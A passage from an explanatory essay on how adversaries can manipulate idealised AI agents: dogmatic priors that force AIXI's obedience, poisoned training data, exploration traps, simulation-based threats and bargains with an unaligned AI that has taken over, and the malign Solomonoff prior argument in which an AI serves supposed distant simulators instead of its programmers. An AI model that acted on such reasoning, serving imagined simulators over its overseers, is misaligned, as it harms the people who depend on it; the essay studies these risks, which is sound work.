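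Kusum's predictor avoids this last problem. Its class includes a hypothesis that uses the rule for the labels and the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. This hypothesis and the predictor give the same forecasts for the inputs, so the input terms cancel in the regret bound, and the predictor's total loss on the labels is at most the length of the rule plus a constant. The same argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its class doesn't include hypotheses that rely on its own forecasts.

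### From predicting to acting

An agent that acts has an additional difficulty because its observations depend on its actions. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's prior with decision theory. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that produce observations and rewards in response to actions. AIXI weights them by a universal prior, updates on its history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a course of action is this expected reward, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1.

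AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had behaved differently. A bad prior about those alternatives can do lasting damage.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as "always play the left-hand slot machine". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. For any small $\varepsilon$, the dogmatic prior is

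$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, since every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ never moves:

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

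With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is still 91% sure after a million obedient steps that disobedience means zero reward forever, because nothing it observes while obeying can test that belief. It therefore values disobeying at 0.09 at most, even if disobeying would bring the maximum reward if that belief is false. If obeying means playing a left-hand machine that pays 0.2 on average, the agent keeps playing it even when the right-hand machine pays 0.9.

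The theorem applies only while the value of continuing to follow $\pi$, as judged by the ordinary mixture $\xi$, is above $\varepsilon$. An agent whose prospects under $\pi$ fall below that level has little to lose by deviating and may do so. The threat also has little effect on very short-sighted agents, because it lies mostly in the future. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences whatever universal prior it has. Leike and Hutter note that with a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior could keep it following a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

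This prior comes from choosing an unusual programming language, though by one measure the language is not very unusual. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a program written for an ordinary language needs only four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. In pure prediction, four extra bits raise the maximum number of mistakes by only about four, but here they determine what the agent does for as long as obedience brings reward.

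### What it would take to do this with evidence

In this theorem, the adversary chooses the agent's prior and has no influence on its evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone who controls only the observations of an ordinary AIXI can make it follow any policy. Proving that would also require showing that some evidence the adversary can produce moves an ordinary prior to something like the dogmatic one.

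Suppose an agent with an ordinary prior earns 0.2 by obeying and expects 0.9 from the alternative if nobody punishes it. It obeys when it gives punishment a probability of at least 7/9. If its prior probability of punishment is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the adversary needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 million. The agent's experience of obeying provides no evidence of punishment, so the adversary must supply evidence that is more likely in a punishing environment than in the alternatives, such as warnings or the sight of other agents being punished.

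If an agent has the right likelihoods, Ville's inequality implies that an empty threat has at most about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of ever convincing it. But 22 staged warnings are enough to convince a naive agent that treats them as independent and assigns each a likelihood ratio of 2.

After that, the adversary can stop. The agent obeys, so its false belief about the action it avoids can last indefinitely, though taking the action would soon produce contrary evidence. An adversary could also act earlier, by poisoning the agent's training data. What the agent concludes from those data becomes its prior when it starts to act, so the adversary may be able to choose part of the prior after all. A malign hypothesis, under which an adversary controls future observations, could have the same effect if it gained enough weight.

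### Exploration and traps

The obvious remedy is to make the agent sometimes try actions that look bad. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that under Thompson sampling, the value of the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible from its current position, whatever the prior. In this method, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would draw an environment other than $\nu$ about one time in 11. It would eventually play the right-hand machine, and if it received any reward, $\nu$ would be ruled out permanently.

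If an agent tests a threat that turns out to be real, it gets zero reward forever, and it then counts as behaving optimally because nothing it could do would change that. Leike's proof that total losses stay small compared with the time elapsed requires an environment that lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption no method is safe, because a real threat and an empty one look identical until the agent tests them. An agent that never tests the threat gives up a better reward if the threat is empty, while an agent that does test it loses everything if the threat is real.

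*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment must try everything, again and again, if its true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose the agent has jumped off a certain ledge $n$ times and decides never to do so again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen and gives maximal rewards forever after jump $n+1$. An agent that never makes that jump would fail to approach optimal behaviour in this environment, so an agent with the guarantee must jump again.

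If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Eventually, the agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to reach anything that could destroy it. An adversary can exploit such an agent without deceiving it. He can build a trap, keep it open and wait, even if the agent is almost sure that it is a trap.

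AIXI itself stops exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, which protects it from such traps but lets an adversary discourage it from exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and trying again is worth at most 0.46. So an adversary who can make that one trial fail may permanently discourage the agent from taking a good action.

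Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. A related idea is for an agent to ask for help when its hypotheses disagree. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. This guarantee doesn't require an expert mentor, but exploration is only as safe as what the mentor chooses to try, so an adversary who advises the mentor can still lead the agent into a trap.

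### Agents that are part of the world they model

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. AIXI's hypotheses include nothing as hard to compute as AIXI itself, so they leave out an adversary who can work out its next action, just as they leave out the one who defeats every prediction.

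The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, using Solomonoff's prior for both. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even when the reward equals the agent's last action. If an adversary chose the actions, the agent might never learn the connection, for the same reason that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn copied bits. Here too, rescaling the probabilities solves the problem for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such harmful actions on its own.

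*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using reflective oracles. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent and everyone it interacts with. They include universes in which other agents of the same kind are predicting it, so the agent gives the truth positive prior weight even when its opponent is as capable as it is. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities, and each side can model the other without contradiction.

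An adversary therefore no longer falls outside the agent's hypotheses merely because it simulates the agent. But the result applies to idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and somebody still has to choose their universal prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents settle into a state where each one does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but an agent can still believe a false threat about what would follow an action it never takes.

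## Adversaries who simulate the agent's surroundings

An adversary with enough computing power could simulate an agent's surroundings and put a copy of the agent inside. The copy would have the original's memories and see what the original sees. An agent that thinks such copies might exist has reason to wonder whether it is one of them, and the adversary can use that doubt to influence the original.

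### Copies that the agent cannot tell from itself

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes Dr. Evil, who plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is reading the same message and will be tortured unless the duplicate surrenders. The real Dr. Evil is safe from torture, but he can't tell whether he is the real one, so Elga concludes that he should surrender.

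The message is true, and Dr. Evil is right about everything the world contains. He is uncertain only about which of its inhabitants he is. Elga argues that people can reasonably give very little credence to ordinary sceptical hypotheses, such as the idea that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat. But if they are confident that copies of them exist, they can't dismiss the idea that they are a copy on the same grounds.

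Rolf Nelson suggests using the same trick against a hostile AI that humans can no longer control. In blog posts collected with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he proposes promising in advance that if people build a friendly AI, it will simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead, rewarding those that spare humanity and punishing the rest. A hostile AI that knows of this promise can't be sure that the world it has just conquered is real.

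In *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), Nelson works out the incentives for a computable version of AIXI. The AI gets 1 for taking over the world and 0.999 for taking it over but leaving people their freedom. If it is in a simulation and harms people, it gets 0. It therefore does better to spare them if it assigns a probability above 0.001 to being in a simulation.

An agent that weights hypotheses by program length will do this as long as the simulation hypothesis is no more than about ten bits longer than the alternative, because $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. Nelson expects the difference to be small. The two programs describe the same history and differ mainly in whether they look for the first powerful AI ever built or the second, which the friendly AI created.

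Nelson considered the plan a last resort with a small chance of success. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its designers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. It might also run many copies of itself, so that it was more likely to be one of those than a copy simulated by the friendly AI.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes rewarding the AI instead of punishing it. A successful future civilisation would simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If an AI took over one of these societies but let its humans live freely on their planet, the civilisation would give it ten real planets. An AI that wants as many planets as possible would lose one by sparing the humans in the real world and gain ten by sparing them in a simulation. It should therefore spare them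 if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. To get the reward, the AI must alter its own code so that it can never harm the humans, and it must do this before it becomes capable enough to test whether its world is real.

Nate Soares objects that humanity's chance of ever becoming such a civilisation might be tiny. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, humans are able to make the trade in only about one history in $4\times10^{22}$, and they would have to offer more than $4\times10^{22}$ planets to save one planet. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and adds that the relevant chance may be humanity's chance as of 200 years ago, when many more outcomes were still possible.

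The promise itself is weak evidence that people will keep it, because people who want to survive would make it either way. The AI has to judge from what else it knows about them. Matolcsi published the proposal mainly to give a future AI some of that other evidence, and promised to help pay for the simulations.

### Two rules for self-location

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.01 probability that an adversary is running 1,000 copies of it, and a 0.99 probability that there are no copies. How confident should it be that it is a copy?

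One rule keeps the probability of each world fixed and divides it equally among the observers there who share the agent's experiences. The agent's credence in being a copy is then 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.01. Another rule weights each world by how many such observers it contains. The world with copies has 1,001 of them and the other world has one, so the credence is

$$\frac{0.01\times 1{,}000}{0.99\times 1+0.01\times 1{,}001}=\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.91$$

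Philosophers call the first rule the self-sampling assumption and the second the self-indication assumption. An agent using the first would refuse Matolcsi's offer, which requires a credence of 9%, but an agent using the second would accept it.

| Copies in the world that has them | Credence in being a copy, dividing within each world | Credence in being a copy, weighting worlds by observers |
|---|---|---|
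| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

An adversary gains almost nothing from extra copies if the agent follows the first rule, so it has to make its claim more believable. If the agent follows the second rule, the adversary can instead claim that more copies exist. For example, an agent that follows the second rule and gives a one in a million chance to the claim that a billion copies exist becomes 99.9% sure that it is a copy.

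The first rule doesn't protect every agent. Suppose the agent wants its copies to have as many planets as possible in total, and assumes that they will all decide as it does. By cooperating, it gives up one planet as the original and expects its copies to gain 0.01 × 1,000 × 10 = 100 planets. It therefore accepts Matolcsi's offer even at a credence of 0.01, as long as the simulators would reward every copy.

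Both rules divide credence equally among the observers within a world. Elga tries to prove that rationality requires this. In his thought experiment, researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga claims that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%. It follows that in the simpler case where both wake up, Al should give equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate.

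Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this argument is circular. Suppose Al would be 90% sure of being Al if both woke up. When he then learns that only one of them has woken, his credence in heads should be

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=0.5$$

It stays at 10% only if he begins with equal credences, which is the conclusion Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still find equal credences reasonable, but they show that a man can favour being Al without contradicting himself. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk. A coin toss has a known probability, but the claim that he is Al may not, and Al may do better to hold a range of credences.

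An agent could thus consistently remain 99% sure that it is the original, which would make it hard to exploit in this way. But if 1,000 copies really exist and reason as it does, each copy will be nearly certain, falsely, that it is the original.

Elga is also uncomfortable that his principle could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each sharing his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. He should then think he is more likely to be one of those brains than the duplicate, and so refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions.

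### Adversaries that the agent only imagines

*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an adversary too far away to send the agent any signal. Suppose programmers build an AI to do what they want, and it identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A superintelligence in a distant part of the universe could simulate many such AIs. If the local AI works out that this is likely, it may conclude that the superintelligence is the most probable cause of its keystrokes and start to serve it.

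Yudkowsky expects this attack to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about what in the world causes its observations. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens on Earth and to take into account, when they make decisions, that the AI is predicting them. And its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, as they do if its goal is to serve whoever is typing. Such a superintelligence would use a little computing power for a chance to control everything the AI might later conquer.

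Because no signal passes between the two, all the damage comes from the AI's own predictions. The superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect simulations that nobody runs, but an AI that predicts the superintelligence well enough would know that nobody runs them. Yudkowsky recommends keeping AIs of limited scope from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that there is little point in trying to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, though he is more optimistic about other ways to prevent the problem.

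### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 Christiano described a version of the attack in which the adversary may not exist in the agent's universe. The universal prior gives some weight to every universe that a program can simulate, and some may contain planners who want to influence the agent. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in detail.

The argument begins with the claim that some very simple universes contain intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours, and a six-byte program can run it in a suitable language. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent beings, and a rule for reading the program's output could fit into about 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. Nobody has found such a pattern, but the universal prior doesn't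 penalise long running times, so life can take any amount of time to evolve.

Some of these beings may discover that their universe has a short program. They can then infer that what happens in it affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. They look for users elsewhere who face important decisions and work out what those users have observed so far. They arrange the part of their universe that a short program would read as output, so that it reproduces those observations exactly. When a user must decide, they change the output to whatever will make the user act as they wish.

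The planners gain influence only if their program is short compared with its rivals. The main rival, called plain physics here, is a program that simulates the agent's universe and reads the data from the agent's camera. The table compares the two programs using invented lengths, because nobody knows the real ones.

| What the program must specify | Plain physics | Planners in another universe |
|---|---|---|
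| Laws and starting conditions | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the output | 100 bits | 30 bits |
| Which user the output is meant for | none | 30 bits |
| Total | 400 bits | 360 bits |

A lead of 40 bits gives the planners' program about a trillion ($2^{40}$) times as much weight as plain physics. Both programs predict the agent's past perfectly, so no past observation changes this ratio. At the decisive moment, the agent is almost certain that the planners' prediction is right. The planners haven't had to falsify any evidence, because the agent's prior already favours their program.

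The planners may have this lead because a program that simulates plain physics has to specify one camera among all the places in the universe where it could read data, and most of these places are useless. The planners concentrate on users who matter to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of planners, and that about one decision in 1,000 is important. On these guesses, the planners save about 30 to 40 bits by ignoring all other universes and decisions.

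*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a comment in which the programmer Wei Dai gets a similar lead by counting copies. Suppose a civilisation in a universe with the same laws as the agent's runs a trillion simulations of the agent's planet. A program needs about as many bits to point to any one of these simulations as to the real planet. Each simulation therefore gets about the same weight as the real planet, and together they get a trillion times as much, again a lead of 40 bits. In this case the universal prior works much like the rule that weights worlds by their number of observers, as long as the copies occupy only a small share of the places that a program could point to.

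### Whether the planners could do it

The planners' program needs no extra bits to describe the switch from correct predictions to lies. Xu points out that it describes only a universe, and that the beings who evolve there decide for themselves when to lie. The dishonest supplier did need extra bits, because a hypothesis such as "sound until delivery 1,000" has to include the number.

A harder problem is that the planners may not be able to control the output. The program needs a rule that turns events in their universe into 0s and 1s, and they can't discover this rule from inside the universe. For every program that prints 1 when a certain event occurs, there is an equally short one that prints 0, and the inhabitants can't tell which program they are in. If the rule involved 80 independent choices among three options, a single guess would be right one time in $3^{80}$. That is a penalty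 of about 127 bits, which would more than cancel a 40-bit lead.

According to Xu, Christiano answers such objections by saying that plain physics faces the same difficulty, since it also needs an output rule that picks out one camera on one planet. If a program has an even chance of inverting every bit it prints, both hypotheses lose one bit and the lead doesn't change. The planners may even have an advantage because, unlike the people who built the camera, they are trying to be read. They can ignore rules they can't hope to control and prepare signals for many others at once, for example in the positions of stars and in the most energetic events they can create. But they live late in the history of a crowded universe, which makes their signals harder to point to.

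They may also prefer to use their resources at home, since they get no feedback on whether their signals have any effect. If only one such civilisation in 100 tries, the argument loses less than seven bits and a 40-bit lead shrinks to about 33, which still gives the planners odds of billions to one. But six conditions that each hold one time in 100 would use up the whole lead. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many unlikely steps it requires, and nobody has a reliable list of them.

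Planners in different universes might want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that a universe whose program is ten bits shorter has about 1,000 times the weight, so the simplest universe whose planners are interested in a particular decision may dominate. A hundred equally simple civilisations could also each act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

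Another objection is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The planners live in a universe that a program can simulate, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, and can at most simulate people who use an approximation. If that approximation runs the planners' own program, they have to simulate a world that simulates them, and each level runs more slowly than the one above. By the time they see which of their outputs somebody reads, they may already have produced it.

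However, the planners may not need an exact simulation. They could reason about users in general terms, just as someone can influence a committee without building a replica of it. They could also simulate a user's world until the user first consults the universal predictor, and prepare a continuation for each possible answer. Each bit of the answer that they can't calculate adds one bit to their program, but the program for plain physics can't calculate that bit either and needs the same addition.

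A user who could build only an approximation would probably favour programs that run quickly. Xu suggests that this might weaken the planners, whose program predicts nothing useful until intelligent life has evolved and simulated other universes. If a program loses one bit for every doubling of its running time, a universe that runs for $2^{200}$ steps loses 200 bits. This would also penalise programs that simulate plain physics, so a practical learner would have to rely on shortcuts that don't simulate a universe.

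How many bits the planners save also depends on how rare their targets are. If only one person in the universe ever consults a universal predictor, the planners can pick that person out with very few bits, as the one who consults it. A description based on plain physics has to locate the same person among everyone similar in every branch of a quantum universe, which might take something like 100 million bits, so the planners would win easily. But if everyone consults such a predictor, the planners need about as many bits as the physical description to single out one person, and they also have to describe their own universe. Even then, the first person to use the predictor, or the one with the most important decision, would be easy to describe and so remain exposed.

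### How long the lead could last

If plain physics is true and computable, the mistake bound for universal learners implies that the planners lose all their influence once the agent has enough data. But like the dishonest supplier, they can wait for the one decision that matters. The bound is little help if the agent can't check whether that decision was right or can't undo its consequences, and it doesn't apply if the world reacts to the predictor's forecasts.

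Wei Dai argues that simulators can keep their influence for longer by ending a simulation once they have changed its course and starting another from a version of the agent's world where nothing has gone wrong yet. New simulations replace those that the agent's observations have ruled out, so the combined weight of the simulations does not decline.

Wyeth answers that a full description of the agent's situation must also specify when the simulators will intervene. A 40-bit lead would be used up after about a trillion moments, or about 35,000 years at one moment per second, because most later moments take more than 40 bits to describe. The agent would eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but Wyeth concedes that it might worry for many years, especially around important decisions.

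### A prior that leaves the agent outside the world

Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives serious weight to simulators, perhaps everyone should, in which case there is no attack. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, above all with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, because the prior in Solomonoff induction does not favor worlds where the induction runs on a computer. Under that prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust.

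The agent is therefore surprised that its data come from a camera attached to a robot, and an explanation based on physics alone needs extra bits to account for this. The simulator hypothesis needs fewer bits, because simulators would be interested only in beings that make decisions. A person would not be surprised by this, since anything that reasons about the universe has to be somewhere in it and have some way of observing it. Wyeth compares the error to arguing that because a thinking being is less likely than a rock, a thinking creator must have made the universe and must want something from its inhabitants.

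Wyeth still doubts that the argument succeeds. For it to work, the simulators' universe has to be simple and yet produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late date may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other mathematically possible universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They also need enormous computing power, and may have to coordinate with rivals whom they can't easily reason about. The agent's universe has to be computable too, and the agent has to be able to work out what the simulators want. His best guess is that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

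Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reaches the same diagnosis but is more worried. In a review published below Xu's essay, she asks the reader to imagine being a creature that wakes up without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards explain that it has godlike intelligence and that they have summoned it to save their world. The creature soon understands that world's laws, and assuming that simulators exist would do little to explain them. But it keeps wondering why it is the summoned creature and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The best answer it can find is that simulators would choose to simulate exactly this point of view, so it starts to serve them instead of the wizards.

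Kosoy calls an agent of this kind Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Its hypotheses have to predict its own observations directly, so a physical theory needs extra rules that connect the physics to the agent's inputs. Malign hypotheses win because they need fewer bits to specify these rules. In the invented example, 100 of the 400 bits in the plain physics hypothesis are for locating the camera. Without them, the planners' hypothesis would be 60 bits longer than plain physics instead of 40 bits shorter.

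If Kosoy is right, the danger can arise even with a computable prior. It requires only a Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and is intelligent enough to estimate, without running simple universes, what their inhabitants tend to want. She therefore expects the problem to affect learners that favour fast programs and learners based on neural networks, and thinks it unsafe to assume an AI will be too limited to reason this way. She believes any robust defence probably has to place the agent inside the world it models, as infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she has worked on, tries to do.

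A commenter on her review suggests a simpler defence, in which an AI stops and asks its supervisors whenever its motives conflict, for instance when serving its supposed simulators would mean harming the people around it. Kosoy replies that an AI that stopped at every slight doubt would never act. If it ignored hypotheses below a probability threshold, the malign ones would still dominate, because a Cartesian agent considers them astronomically more likely than the truth.

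Placing the agent inside the world does not protect it from an adversary who really makes copies of it. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes an AI that already reasons about the physical causes of its observations. If a million copies of that AI exist, that fact is relevant to where it is. A designer who removes the planners' unfair advantage still has to choose a rule for self-location.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

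Suppose a distant superintelligence really runs a million copies of an AI, and the copies and the original all conclude that they are probably simulated. The million copies are right and only the original is wrong, so on average the belief is as accurate as it could be. If the simulators reward obedience, the AI and its copies may also do better on average by obeying, in which case the simulators have steered the AI without harming it. But only the original acts in the real world, and the people who depend on it may lose everything.

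In the discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky distrusts any safeguard that works by removing false beliefs, because a superintelligence could make an early AI's belief that it is in a simulation true. Simulating the AI would take the superintelligence few resources. Christiano answers that calling such beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. He considers giving every observer equal weight a failure of learning. An AI that keeps wrongly predicting signs of a simulation should eventually learn to stop, however many simulated copies of it exist.

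How quickly an AI learns that it is not in a simulation depends on what it expects simulators to do. Suppose it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and thinks that simulators would reveal themselves with probability 1/2 on each occasion. Every uneventful occasion halves its odds of being in a simulation, so 17 of them bring its credence below one half. If it expects simulators to intervene only once, at the moment of greatest consequence, uneventful occasions before then barely change its credence.

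The malign prior does not require anyone to run a simulation. If the planners' universe does not exist, the agent's prior badly misrepresents the world, and the agent can expect to lose by acting on it. If every computable universe exists, as some philosophers and physicists have suggested, it is less clear that the agent is wrong. Wyeth's change of mind partly answers this. Whatever exists, an agent has no good reason to be surprised that it is part of the world, so any credence in simulators that rests on this surprise is a mistake.

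An agent might try to protect itself by resolving never to do what simulators want, so that they gain nothing by simulating it. Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagree about whether this could work. To apply such a policy, the agent first needs beliefs about its situation. A malign hypothesis isn't marked as such, and the agent may take it for an ordinary prediction that all but one of its options will end in disaster.

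## What makes evidence hard to fake in the physical world

An adversary that has to act in the agent's own world needs money, time or effort to fake evidence, and can alter only some of what the agent observes. These limits protect the agent to the extent that they make the evidence it sees less likely to be fake.

### The ceiling on credibility

Suppose that if a hypothesis $H$ is false, there is a probability $a$ that an adversary replaces everything the agent sees with a perfect imitation of the evidence for $H$. Any evidence $e$ then turns up under a false $H$ with probability at least $a$ times $P(e\mid H)$, so

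$$\frac{P(e\mid H)}{P(e\mid \text{not }H)}\le\frac{P(e\mid H)}{a\,P(e\mid H)}=\frac{1}{a}$$

For example, suppose an honest source always confirms $H$ if $H$ is true and confirms it one time in ten if $H$ is false. An honest confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The agent's prior is 0.001, and there is a 1% chance that one adversary controls every source.

| Sources that agree | Ratio if all are surely honest | Ratio with a 1% chance of common control | Posterior with that chance |
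|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 | 0.09 |

Agreement from sources beyond the third adds almost no evidence. The forged board minutes that Claudius accepted had a ceiling of 10, and more documents from the same newsroom would not have raised it.

A second group of sources under separate control is worth much more. If it also has a 1% chance of being controlled by an adversary, independently of the first, the combined ceiling is 10,000 and the posterior can reach 0.91. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single party controls both groups, the ceiling falls to about 910 and the posterior to 0.48. An agent with ten sources therefore usually learns more by finding out who controls them than by adding another source.

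Evidence can also be much weaker than its maximum because its sources agree too well. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) model identity parades in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One parade in 100 is biased, and its witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. With even prior odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. With ten, it is only about 59%, because witnesses at a fair parade would rarely all agree, so their unanimity suggests that the parade was biased.

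Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously condemned him. An adversary who knows that an agent distrusts unanimous evidence can plant a dissenter, so this distrust doesn't raise the limit on how confident the evidence can justifiably make the agent.

### How cost lowers the chance of faking

If forging a safety certificate is free and one in five makers of unsafe products would do it, $a$ is 20% and a certificate has a ceiling of 5. If forging costs enough to deter all but one in 50 of those would-be forgers, $a$ falls to 0.4% and the ceiling rises to 250.

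Cost doesn't always stop people from lying, though. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses a sender who knows the truth and incurs a higher cost for a bigger lie. The cost may come from fines after random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

In one version of his leading example, a product's quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to rate the product at its true quality, while the supplier wants a rating 0.25 higher. The supplier loses the square of the distance between the rating it gets and the one it wants, plus $k$ times the square of any exaggeration.

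If lies are free, the supplier's claims are uninformative. When lies are costly, with $k=1$, a supplier whose quality is 0.5 claims 0.74. The buyer knows how much suppliers exaggerate, so she correctly rates the product at 0.5. If the supplier truthfully claimed 0.5, the buyer would still adjust for exaggeration and rate it at 0.28. The supplier therefore pays to exaggerate to avoid being underrated.

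No supplier can claim a quality above 1, so everyone above about 0.66 claims exactly 1, and the buyer can't tell them apart. If lies cost four times as much, a supplier at 0.5 claims only 0.56, and only those above 0.90 claim 1. In both cases, a buyer who took every claim at face value would overrate almost every product.

A tester who expects faking can allow for it in the pass mark. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator who wants to approve products with a score of at least 0, when approval is worth 1 to every maker. In one example, scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and faking an extra $d$ points costs $2d/(1+d)$.

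If the regulator sets the pass mark at 0, makers whose products score between −1 and 0 fake the missing points, and 20% of all products pass when they shouldn't. If she sets it at 1, makers whose products score below 0 have to fake more than one point, which costs more than approval is worth. Makers whose products score between 0 and 1 still fake the difference, because it costs them less than approval is worth, so the regulator approves exactly the products she wants.

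When faking costs less, the regulator can't set a passing score high enough to deter it. At a cost of $1.3d/(1+d)$, a maker whose product scores just below 0 could fake even the top score of 2 for about 0.87. The best test approves such products 13% of the time without any faking, so their makers gain nothing by faking. At a cost of $d/(1+d)$, the best test must also reject good products 20% of the time, so that makers of very bad products don't find it worthwhile to imitate them. If faking is free, no test of this kind is informative, and the regulator needs some way to detect faking.

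A more revealing test can cause more faking, because it makes a good result more valuable. In Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), *Dynamic Test Design*, an employer tests a worker on probation, and a bad worker can, with effort, imitate a good one. If the test is too revealing, he imitates and she can't tell them apart, so she has to use less revealing tests for longer. She either makes the right decision but loses from the delay, or decides at once and risks a mistake. She does best to look for failures when a bad worker expects little from the job, and for successes when he already expects to keep it, since he then has the least reason to imitate.

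### Checks that the adversary cannot predict

An agent can make faking riskier by choosing its checks at random. Suppose a company says that its AI model answers 80% of users' requests correctly, and an auditor suspects that the figure is 75%. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple spot-checking method for such cases. The auditor might collect 400 new requests, ask the company to grade its model's answer to each, and then regrade a few randomly chosen answers.

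If the model got 300 of 400 answers right and the company reports 320, the company has to lie about at least 20 grades, or 5% of the total. Twenty random checks would miss every lie about 36% of the time, 60 checks about 5% of the time, and 90 checks about 1% of the time. The company must hand over all its grades before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

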